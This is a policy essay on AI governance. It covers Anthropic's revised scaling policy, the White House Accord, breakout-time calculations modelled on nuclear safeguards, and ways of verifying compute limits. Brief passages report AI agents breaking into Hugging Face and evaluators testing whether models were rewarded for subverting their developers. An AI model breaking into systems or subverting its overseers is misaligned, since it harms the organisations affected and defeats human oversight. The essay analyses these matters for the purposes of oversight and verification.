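The most important example of a company rewriting its commitments is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Earlier versions made "if-then" commitments that once a model reached a given capability, Anthropic would add specified safeguards or else pause. Gallagher calls this the strongest safety commitment that any leading AI company had made. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, dropped the promise to pause if Anthropic could not meet its own safety thresholds. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor (*Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, 2026).

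People at Anthropic gave two reasons. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told *TIME* that the company could not make commitments on its own while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said that the old rules created enormous pressure to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities, since admitting to them could force a ruinous slowdown. He did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements, but a company that is punished for finding a danger has a reason to look less carefully.

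Critics reply that a pause would be needed only when it was expensive, so a promise that disappears under commercial pressure offers little protection. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because the investors and computing providers who pay for training would not accept limits on their returns. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers accused companies of moving the goalposts, and the institute asked Anthropic to restore the pledge. Karnofsky's worry about biased testing also supports letting outsiders judge a model's capabilities, which would reduce the bias without giving up the pause.

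Gallagher partly accepts Anthropic's argument. She thinks the old policy failed because it applied only to Anthropic, and that every company should have to meet a minimum standard. Anthropic's original rule probably would have hurt it badly if it had required a pause while rivals kept working. But the change removed the part of the policy that would have mattered most in an emergency, and nobody outside the company had the power to object.

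### Why each company watches the others

To illustrate Kaplan's reason, suppose firms A and B have each promised to hold back a risky model until its safeguards are ready. The payoffs below are invented and cover everything each firm cares about, including profit and safety.

| | B keeps its pledge | B breaks its pledge |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its pledge** | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
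| **A breaks its pledge** | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

A does best by keeping its pledge if B keeps its own (4 against 3) and by breaking it if B breaks its own (2 against 0). Both firms prefer that both keep their pledges, but neither wants to be the only one to do so.

A's choice therefore depends on how much it trusts B. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B keeping its pledge. A's expected payoff is 4*p* if it keeps its own pledge and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) if it breaks it. The two are equal when *p* is two thirds, so A keeps its pledge only if it thinks B is at least that likely to do the same.

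Pledges that depend on rivals keeping theirs are harder to sustain when there are more firms. Suppose there are six, and a pledge is worth keeping only if all the others keep theirs, so one firm's breach can lead the rest to abandon their pledges. Even if each of a firm's five rivals is 90% likely to keep its pledge, independently of the others, the chance that all five will is only 59%.

Better information about rivals helps here, but not if the reward for cheating is larger. If a firm gets 5 instead of 3 for breaking its pledge while its rival keeps to it, breaking is better whatever the rival does. A penalty between 1 and 2 would restore the original problem of trust, and a larger one would make keeping the pledge better in every case.

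It is hard to tell which of these situations the AI companies are in. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed having the option to slow or pause development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. But the Future of Life Institute points out that every such offer depends on companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time under terms that others can verify. No company offered to go first, and none defined what would start a pause, what would end it or who would decide. A firm that sincerely wanted everyone to pause might make this offer, but so might a firm that never expected the conditions to be met, because it wouldn't have to do anything until they were.

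### The White House Accord

The newest attempt to bind the companies together is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed on 29 September 2026. The six are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes a single page with four layers of control:

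1. Internal controls monitor models during training and use for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and prevent them from hacking or otherwise gaining unintended access to computer systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and fixes problems.
3. An independent external auditor assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the team and the auditor.

The Accord is not legally enforceable. The companies agreed to it voluntarily, and the text says only that it may make sense "over time" to turn the steps into legislation. Trump called it "morally binding". It has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to the law firm Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), so a signatory that openly abandoned its controls would face no penalty under the Accord.

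Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the Accord also does not specify who may act as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could have its controls assessed by the firm that designed them, or agree on an audit scope that leaves out the main risks. These gaps are real, although Desai runs a company that sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter requirements.

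The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. These meetings could give each company more confidence in the others, which they seem to need, judging by the payoff table. But Crowell & Moring warns that the meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development.

By early December, government oversight had begun only in a limited sense. On 4 October Trump announced a task force led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October and commissioned a study of AI risks from the president's science advisers. Neither coordinating policy nor reporting on AI amounts to inspecting the companies. The AI-generated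 summary attached to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) mentions a plan for a 10-person board to oversee AI safety, which would be closer to supervision.

The task force met the signatories on 3 December to set dates. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December. They committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have a board committee review compliance by then. Reuters named no auditor that had started work. The dates still improve on the September text, because outsiders can now see whether a company is late.

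### The case for voluntary commitments

The strongest argument for voluntary commitments is that companies can make them quickly. Six competitors signed the Accord within months of serious incidents in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems, while Congress was still considering a bill. They can also cover the period before a law exists. The companies that signed the 2023 commitments said they intended to follow them until regulations on the same issues came into force.

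Voluntary measures also allow learning. AI companies know their systems best, and the technology changes faster than most legislation. Wang and colleagues accept that companies can try different ways of meeting a goal and use the same approach in several countries. Some useful practices have come out of this, such as Anthropic's public page matching each of its commitments to what it has done about it. Gallagher cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025 but found the frameworks' effectiveness uncertain.

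Legislatures can then build on what the companies have tried. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the European Union's code of practice places similar obligations on the companies that sign it. The FRONTIER Act, now before Congress, shares many of the Accord's principles, including independent outside evaluation. Gallagher thinks working with the industry's existing approach was the only way to get any of the early laws passed.

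A law built on company frameworks can inherit their weaknesses. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate, much thinner framework to satisfy it, which left the detailed promises in its Responsible Scaling Policy outside the law. An auditor who checked Anthropic against the thinner document would probably find full compliance.

Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would count as fulfilment, match each company's role in the industry, and require a public progress report, perhaps six months after signing. None of this needs legislation. The White House adopted part of it in its 2024 commitments on image-based sexual abuse, which gave Meta and Microsoft different duties because they run different platforms.

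## Working out how much harm one breach could do, and how soon

Some states and companies will break whatever rules they accept, so the first step in designing a regime is to estimate how much harm a single breach could do and how quickly. The estimate determines how often inspectors need to visit, how long officials can spend arguing about the evidence, and whether they need permission to act before anything has gone wrong. A regime for late paperwork can take years over each case, but if a banned weapon takes three months to build, inspectors and officials have to find the breach, assess the evidence and respond within those three months.

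The calculation uses breakout time and the time margin:

M = B − (D + F + R)

M is the time margin, B is breakout time, and D, F and R are the times needed for detection, a finding and a response. The regime passes the test only if M is above zero. The response ends when the dangerous work stops, so if sanctions take two years to make a government stop, R is two years.

Designers should base these numbers on bad cases rather than averages, because a cheat will choose the time and method that suit it best. If detection takes 120 days on average, it will sometimes take 200.

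### The nuclear model

The IAEA begins with the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of nuclear material from which it cannot rule out someone making a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 (the isotope that sustains a chain reaction) in highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20% uranium-235. These amounts allow for losses during manufacture.

The IAEA then estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into metal parts for a bomb. The conversion times below come from the 2022 edition of its safeguards glossary, and the detection goals from the 2001 edition. Those goals apply unless the agency has concluded that a state has no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

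| Material | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | One month |
| Pure compounds of either, such as oxides | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| Either material in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Uranium below 20% enrichment | 3–12 months | One year |

The conversion times are deliberately pessimistic. They assume the state has already built its factories, tested the process on substitute materials and made all the other parts of the bomb. They exclude the time needed for transport and final assembly.

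Even so, the goals leave little or no time margin. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the agency's guidance that detection time should roughly match conversion time, which uses up the whole period before anyone has made a finding or responded. The problem is worse for metal, because a state that removed it the day after a monthly inspection could finish the parts in ten days, almost three weeks before the next visit. Cameras and seals might raise the alarm sooner, but monthly inspections alone would not detect the removal in time.

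Iran's last known uranium stock included 440.9 kg enriched up to 60%. That amount contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities, which fits the IAEA director general's warning that it could be enough for as many as ten bombs. The agency's guidelines call for monthly checks on such material, but according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026), the IAEA had not been able to verify the stock since the bombing of June 2025, 17 months earlier.

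### How the 2015 Iran agreement lengthened breakout to a year

The 2015 agreement between Iran and six world powers centered on breakout time, which the White House defined as the time Iran would need to acquire enough material for one nuclear weapon if it broke its commitments. The White House estimated this time at two to three months before the deal and promised that it would be at least a year for the first decade.

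The time depends on how fast a country can enrich uranium and how much enriched uranium it already has, so the agreement limited both. American officials said, in statements collected by the United States Institute of Peace (USIP), that Iran would cut its installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, by two thirds and its stock of low-enriched uranium from about 10,000 kg to 300 kg. The Arms Control Association's *Appendix D* gives the final centrifuge limit as 6,104 of Iran's oldest type, of which 5,060 were allowed to enrich uranium. Iran also accepted limits on developing better centrifuges, which could have enriched uranium faster.

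The design seems to have worked while Iran kept to it. Arms Control Association (2021) cites a January 2019 US intelligence assessment that Iran's compliance had lengthened the time from a few months to about a year. After the United States withdrew and Iran began exceeding the limits, it shrank again. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated in May 2025 that Iran needed "probably less than one week".

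Going back to the old limits would not have restored the full year of breakout time, because removing machines and material does not erase experience. American officials told the Congressional Research Service that Iran had learned from running more advanced centrifuges, so it could break out faster even with the same restrictions.

The one-year figure also covered only the sites Iran had declared, although the US government thought Iran was more likely to use secret ones. On the other hand, it measured only the time needed to produce material for one bomb. Designing and building the weapon would take longer, and the Arms Control Association thinks a state would be very unlikely to risk everything for one untested device. A year was therefore too optimistic an estimate if Iran used secret sites, and probably too pessimistic if it used declared ones.

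### The calculation for the invented agreement

For AI, the equivalent calculation divides the computation that a dangerous system needs by the speed of the chips:

B = C ÷ (N × s × u)

C is the computation in FLOP, N is the number of chips, s is each chip's rated speed, and u is the share of that speed that a real training run achieves. The worked example rounds an H100's speed to 1e15 FLOP per second and assumes that u is 40%, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips.

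In the invented agreement, the 100,000 hidden H100-equivalents deliver 4e19 FLOP per second, so a training run passes the cap of 1e26 FLOP after about 29 days and reaches the danger line of 1e27 after about 289. Suppose the twenty states must also declare their chips, so that the secret run is a breach from its first day. If the others take 120 days to detect it, 60 to make a finding and 60 to stop it, they stop it on day 240, about 49 days before it reaches the danger line.

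But if better training methods cut the requirement to a third each year, breakout time falls with it:

| Years after the agreement starts | Computation for the dangerous system | Breakout time | Time margin | Largest hidden stock that still leaves a margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1e27 FLOP | 289 days | 49 days | About 120,000 chips |
| 1 | 3.3e26 FLOP | 96 days | −144 days | About 40,000 chips |
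| 2 | 1.1e26 FLOP | 32 days | −208 days | About 13,000 chips |
| 3 | 3.7e25 FLOP | 11 days | −229 days | About 4,500 chips |

The margin disappears after about two months. Shortly after the second year, the danger line drops below the cap, and a state can then train the dangerous system without breaking the rule.

A cheating state could also benefit from waiting. If the other parties are more likely to notice a running data centre than a warehouse of idle chips, the state could keep its chips switched off for a year and then finish in 96 days.

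A model trained legally can shorten the time further, much as Iran's enriched uranium did. Suppose that after two years the cheating state uses the latest methods to train a model openly up to the cap of 1e26 FLOP, then continues the run in secret. It would then have only about 1.1e25 FLOP left to do, which its hidden chips could finish in just over three days.

Missing this deadline may be worse for AI than for most technologies. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, points out that a system trained on 10,000 or 100,000 chips may then run on a few. Copying it is easy, and other states could probably never confirm that its owner had deleted every copy. Barnett would also count a system as dangerous if it could do enough AI research to help build a catastrophic successor, which sets a lower threshold for danger than direct harm alone would.

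### How quickly better methods cut the computation needed

The threefold rate is near the bottom of the published range. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At a factor of 60, the breakout time in the invented agreement would fall from 289 days to under five within a year, and the danger line would drop below the cap after about seven months.

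The estimates differ partly because capability is hard to measure over long periods. Old tests become too easy for new models, and old models score nothing on new tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests to put models from different years on one scale. It gave each model a capability number and each test a difficulty number, so that a model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score about 50%. The resulting estimates of efficiency gains were higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them.

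Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single scale is a simplification. Anthropic's models scored higher on a coding test than the scale predicted, and lower on a test involving images. The computation needed for a particular dangerous skill, such as designing a pathogen, could therefore fall much faster or more slowly than the average.

Researchers also disagree about where the gains come from. An earlier study found that the computation needed halved every eight months, a fall by a factor of about 2.8 a year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that much of this progress depended on developers using ever more computation, because some new methods bring large savings only in large training runs. Two such changes may account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023. One was the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the other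 was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

If that is right, a cap on training might slow the progress that weakens the cap, because researchers would have fewer large runs in which to find and use such methods. A cheater with few chips would also gain less than the average. But the evidence is partly extrapolated, so it would be unwise to base a treaty on the low end of a twentyfold range.

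### What it costs to restore the margin

The parties can lower the threshold, reduce the stock of hidden chips, detect breaches faster or authorise a response in advance.

The parties would have to cut the cap to 3.3e25 FLOP after one year and 1.1e25 after two to keep it at a tenth of the danger line. Lowering the cap reduces the head start from legal training and keeps dangerous systems illegal. It doesn't by itself address hidden chips, because a state that secretly ignores one cap can ignore a lower one too.

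A low threshold also burdens people who pose no danger. A thousand H100s would need almost eight years to reach 1e26 FLOP, so the original cap affects only the largest developers. The same chips would reach 1e24, the strictest cap among the real proposals, in 29 days. That cap could stop a group of universities or a drug company from training a model for its own field. Barnett would let some narrow, safe projects go ahead, but inspectors would have to check what each project was doing, which could expose private data and trade secrets.

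Enforcement becomes more expensive as well. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, about what 10,000 H100s need. Between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres draw enough power for 100 H100s. Most of these probably aren't training AI, but inspectors might have to confirm that for each one.

**A smaller hidden stock.** If stopping a breach takes 240 days, the parties can tolerate at most about 40,000 hidden chips after one year and 13,000 after two. The second figure is close to the smallest stock they could hope to find. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that sites with around 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable, chiefly by satellite, but only if nobody is trying to conceal them. A state might also divide its chips among smaller sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements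 About AI Development*, warn that several groups of perhaps 5,000 chips could carry out a large run together.

The parties would therefore need to track chips from the factory onwards and count those already sold. Governments would have to open military sites to inspectors from rival states, which many would resist.

Faster detection helps, but it soon stops being enough. After one year, the breakout time is 96 days, while the finding and the response alone take 120. Even a regime that detected the breach on the day it began would act too late. Detecting breaches faster also means acting on weaker evidence, so inspectors would raise more false alarms.

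**A response authorised in advance** saves the time governments would otherwise spend deciding what to do. The parties could agree, for example, that any suspect site must switch off its chips within ten days of an alarm and keep them off during the investigation. If they also halved detection time to 60 days, they would need 70 days in all and would have a margin of 26 days after one year. The Iran agreement's "snapback" procedure for restoring sanctions was a version of this.

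Innocent sites will sometimes have to shut down. If each of the twenty states has a 10% chance of a false alarm each year, the parties should expect about two wrongful shutdowns a year. They could agree to compensate the owners, but governments would still dislike giving up the right to decide each case.

After two years, even faster detection with an automatic shutdown fails, because detection and shutdown together take 70 days and breakout takes only 32. If the parties had also reduced the hidden stock to 20,000 chips, breakout would take 161 days, leaving a margin of 91 days.

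The parties could also slow improvements in training methods. Barnett thinks restraining AI for more than a few months would probably require some limits on research, and suggests tracking researchers and interviewing them regularly. Relatively few people can advance the leading systems, which makes them easier to track. But the limits would also block research that makes ordinary AI cheaper, and they would be far less effective if AI systems could do the research.

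### Is training computation a good measure of danger?

The amount of computation used to train a model is a poor guide to what it can do. Two models trained with the same amount may differ greatly in capability because one developer has better data or methods. Developers can also make a finished model more capable by letting it work longer on each problem, which adds nothing to its training total. A threshold based on training computation could therefore burden a harmless large model and miss a dangerous small one.

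Supporters of thresholds accept much of this. Scher and Thiergart say the size of a training run is only "sometimes" a proxy for risk. Ideally, they would restrict AI according to a safety case, a reasoned argument that a particular system is safe, but they think researchers don't yet understand AI safety well enough to base an agreement on such arguments.

Their main reply is still that inspectors can count chips before a system exists but can test its abilities only afterwards. Barnett adds that if a model becomes dangerous only when it runs with a very large amount of extra computation, running it that way may also require a large cluster that inspectors already monitor.

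The reply is convincing if two conditions that Barnett sets out are met. Advanced models must need large, monitored clusters, and any model that someone can train below the threshold must be safe. Both conditions may hold when an agreement starts but fail a few years later. Computation is therefore a reasonable way to decide which projects to inspect, provided that the parties regularly test models' abilities and adjust the threshold in light of the results, but it would be a bad reason to assume that every model below the threshold is safe.

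### Signs that the estimate is out of date

Several developments should prompt the parties to redo the calculation:

- A model trained below the cap matches older models trained well above it, especially on tests of dangerous skills.
- Developers get large improvements by running finished models for longer.
- Someone completes a large training run across many small or distant sites.
- New chips or better software raise the amount of useful computation per second.
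- Chip makers' sales records show more chips than the parties have declared.
- Inspectors lose access, or a practice exercise takes longer than the plan allows.

Iran's nuclear programme is now an extreme example of the last of these. The Associated Press reports that the IAEA does not know the exact location of an enrichment plant that Iran declared at Isfahan in June 2025, or whether it contains nuclear material. Nobody can calculate a reliable breakout time for a country in that position.

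A yearly review would be too slow for the invented agreement. Its 49-day margin would be gone in about two months if the computation needed fell threefold a year, and in 17 days if it fell sixtyfold. The parties could start with a much larger margin, or have the cap fall on a fixed schedule unless they vote to hold it. A schedule would make delay less dangerous, because the cap would still fall if the vote deadlocked.

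## Detecting breaches

The invented agreement allows 120 days to detect a secret training run. Whether inspectors can meet that deadline depends on their equipment, their access and how the parties wrote the rule. Some breaches leave only a computer file rather than an object that anyone can recognise.

### Rules that inspectors can check

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. Having such a missile was a breach, so inspectors did not need to establish what it was for. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) describes how thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years. They watched every truck that left to confirm that none carried the banned SS-20 missile, and Soviet inspectors did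 the same at a plant in Utah. Even so, the treaty eventually collapsed in a dispute over the range of one Russian missile.

AI chips are hard to police because the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. Andersson Sundén and colleagues contrast them with sarin, which has no civilian use. Chemical inspectors have also dealt with dual-use materials, such as Syria's chlorine, but a forbidden training run, unlike a chemical attack, may have no victims or witnesses.

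The people who write the rules can make this easier by replacing questions about purpose with questions about quantity:

| Rule | What inspectors would have to find out |
|---|---|
| Declare every AI chip | Whether a chip is in the register |
| Do not train above 1e26 FLOP | How much computation the chips did, and on what |
| Do not train a dangerous system | What the finished system can do |
| Do not do research that would speed up dangerous AI | What people are working on, and where it might lead |

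Each rule is harder to check than the one above it, but closer to the harm the parties want to prevent. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 mechanisms for checking limits on research, the hardest case. Even here, some mechanisms check how declared chips are used, while others target secret projects or high-risk organisations.

Requiring owners to declare their chips makes breaches easier to prove, because an undeclared cluster is a breach whatever its owner used it for. Inspectors who find one do not have to reconstruct a training run. The rule also catches owners who forgot to file a form, so a missing declaration does not by itself show that the owner was running a secret project.

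### Declarations, satellites and inspectors

A declaration lists what a party is willing to admit it owns and does, so it may be incomplete, as Syria's was in 2013. Declarations are useful mainly because they give inspectors specific claims that other evidence can contradict.

Some evidence of breaches comes from "national technical means", the treaty term for a state's own satellites, listening posts and seismic sensors. A state can use satellites without anyone's permission. Satellite images show buildings, power lines and cooling equipment, but not what the chips inside are computing.

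Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied how past treaties handled evidence from national technical means, using the Alva Myrdal Centre's database at Uppsala University, which covers 99 mechanisms for checking compliance in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. Ten clauses forbid interference with national technical means and seven forbid concealment, all in bilateral treaties. A multilateral treaty that protected this kind of monitoring would be new.

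On-site inspectors can count chips, look for tampering and install cameras. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's paper suggests that such visits could start almost immediately with existing technology. But a visit shows only the state of the rooms the inspectors enter, on the day they enter them.

In the database's two-party treaties, states inspect each other 95% of the time. Treaties among many parties use inspectors from an international body 47.4% of the time, about ten times the rate for two-party treaties. An international body would suit the invented agreement, because twenty states inspecting one another would need 190 separate relationships. A neutral body's findings are also harder to dismiss as political. But the database records what treaties provide for, not how many breaches each method caught, so it is weak evidence about which method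 works best.

An international body would struggle to hire people who understand the work. Inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

Some treaties also allow challenge inspections, in which one party demands a visit to a suspect site in another. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives every member this right, yet no member used it in the convention's first 25 years. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say that challenge inspections go unused when the suspect has a great power as its patron. They give no figures for this, but Syria under Russian protection fits the pattern. Accusers probably also worry about having to reveal how they learned about the site, and about looking foolish if the inspectors find nothing.

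Under the proposed remedy, an unusual reading in power or chip data would automatically trigger an inspection. No state would have to accuse another, which removes the diplomatic problem, but the trigger has to be accurate enough that governments will tolerate the inspections it causes.

Cameras, seals and sensors can monitor a site between inspectors' visits. International inspectors use remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate of inspectors whom states send to each other, and the organisation preparing for the nuclear test ban has a monitoring network of 337 facilities. This equipment covers only the places where someone has installed it. When a camera stops sending pictures, inspectors have to work out whether it malfunctioned or someone disabled it.

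### Following the chips

If inspectors tracked every AI chip from the factory to the data centre, new chips could not easily reach a secret site. Koopmanschap and Barten think this is feasible because so few companies are involved. A few companies make the lithography machines and processors, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that advanced AI chips need.

Inspectors could detect a large breach by checking a small random sample of chips. Suppose a state's register lists a million chips, but 100,000 of them are really at a secret site. If inspectors choose 30 entries at random and ask to see each chip, they have a 96% chance of choosing at least one that is missing. The missing chip might be a clerical error, but inspectors would know where to look harder.

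This check cannot find chips that were never in the register, and millions were sold before any register existed. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's estimate that 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips can be traced to the company that owns them. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million are in China and the rest belong to smaller or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these, leaving about a million unaccounted for, which is ten times the hidden stock in the invented agreement.

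Koopmanschap and Barten's paper, published in July 2026, divides the task into three sub-problems: stopping monitored chips from doing forbidden work, keeping new chips out of unmonitored sites, and finding sites that are already hidden. The eight proposals they reviewed focus most on monitored chips. They argue that as dangerous training comes to need fewer chips, the search for hidden sites will fail first, because small sites look like ordinary buildings and there are far more buildings to check.

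Cooling equipment is the main sign of a large data centre in satellite images. Joshua Clymer's classifier found every data centre in his sample above 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, but missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude from his analysis that sites down to about 10 megawatts are mostly detectable if nobody is hiding them.

They caution that the figure rests on this single analysis. It shows that detection is possible at that scale, but it doesn't show that smaller sites are safe, and intelligence agencies may have better methods than those in published research. If a state is actively hiding its chips, they cannot rule out secret facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, a range they call very uncertain. The hidden stock in the invented agreement is at the top of that range.

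### Monitoring on and beside the chip

Inspectors can find a data centre without learning how its owner uses it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that had not been peer reviewed, examines ways to check this for projects that use thousands of chips for months.

One way to detect breaches is to build monitoring into the chip, which could keep a signed record of which program and data produced a particular model. This gives the most detailed view of any method, but today's chips have poor security. Intel reported that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's comparable security features in 2024. Hardware faults usually cannot be repaired after manufacture, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

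Inspectors could instead attach separate devices to existing chips. Network taps would copy a random sample of the data passing between chips, and other sensors would measure how much power the chips use. Inspectors would then rerun parts of the declared work on computers they trust, and check that the results match and that the declared work accounts for all the power used. These methods are less precise, so a small forbidden project could go undetected within the margin of error. They might also require millions of devices, and engineers have not yet solved several technical problems.

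### Whistleblowers and interviews

People can reveal things that no sensor measures, such as a project's purpose or the existence of an undeclared site. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4 and 1,254 to Gemini, and neither list is likely to include the people who built and maintained the data centres. Scher and colleagues would also interview cooling technicians and hardware suppliers. Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, so states could start them quickly.

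Scher and colleagues expect whistleblowers to come forward because states would adopt their treaty only if many people feared AI. That may be too optimistic, since a government running a secret project can choose staff who do not share that fear. Fewer people may also know about a project as AI systems do more of the work. And a whistleblower can be mistaken or have a grudge, so inspectors need other evidence before they rely on a whistleblower's claims.

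Staff will also keep quiet if they think they will be fired for talking. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three employees. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputed this. One said his former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If that is true, the dismissals, whatever their reason, may have made it harder to learn about problems at OpenAI.

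### Evaluators inside AI companies

Some AI companies now let outside evaluators work on their premises. This resembles the arrangement at Votkinsk, except that the companies choose their inspectors and negotiate the terms.

The most extensive access described so far is at Anthropic. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six employees of METR, a non-profit that assesses AI risks, have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessors. They have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Other evaluators get less access, and those in the lowest of three tiers need Anthropic's approval to publish.

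An earlier METR project, separate from this programme, shows why access matters. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. METR had seen a private version of the risk report and a lot of other unpublished data, without which questioning the company's judgement would have been much harder.

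On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms for Apollo, which will have six people inside OpenAI for four months to test, among other things, whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers and whether OpenAI would notice if a model tried. Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say that it refused.

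Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo can speak to, and that Transluce can access only the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved. The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI, but the restrictions are in the published terms. thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

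Financial ties can also compromise evaluators. Anthropic pays Accenture directly to act as an embedded evaluator, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

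Even a fully independent evaluator can miss things. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that test results are hard to apply outside the settings of the test. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, three outside researchers had six days on site. Mother Jones reports that they had so much material to review that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. Evaluators inside one company also cannot find a secret data centre elsewhere.

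### Combining the evidence

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of evidence: security features in the chips, network taps, power and other physical sensors, whistleblower programmes, interviews, and national intelligence. Each layer is supposed to show whether the declared work happened as described, whether it followed the rules, whether known data centres are doing anything else, and whether there are any hidden data centres.

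A careful cheat will choose the kind of breach that inspectors are least likely to detect, so a regime's weakest form of detection limits how well it works. Suppose inspectors would catch 95% of false declarations, 95% of declared work that breaks the rules and 90% of undeclared work at known sites, but only 30% of hidden sites. A careful cheat would use a hidden site, so the chance of catching them is about 30%, and spending more on checking declarations will not raise it.

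This agrees with Koopmanschap and Barten's warning about hidden sites. Baker and colleagues are somewhat more hopeful, because chip tracking and whistleblowers can still work when chips are spread over many small sites. But they expect states could get around the technical layers until engineers make substantial progress. For now, a regime would have to rely mostly on people, intelligence agencies and ordinary inspections.

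### False alarms

Suppose inspectors monitor 100 sites and one of them is in breach. Their test flags 90% of sites that are in breach and, by mistake, 5% of innocent ones. The probability that a flagged site is guilty is:

P = (p × d) ÷ (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Suppose 1% of sites are in breach, and a test detects 90% of breaches but also flags 5% of compliant sites. Among 100 sites, the test will flag an average of 0.9 sites in breach and about five compliant ones. A flagged site therefore has only about a 15% chance of being in breach, even though the test sounds accurate.

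A second test of the same quality greatly reduces false alarms if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. Only 5% of the five innocent sites would fail again, so a site that fails both tests is guilty about 77% of the time. But a guilty site now has two chances to pass, so the share of breaches that inspectors miss rises from 10% to 19%.

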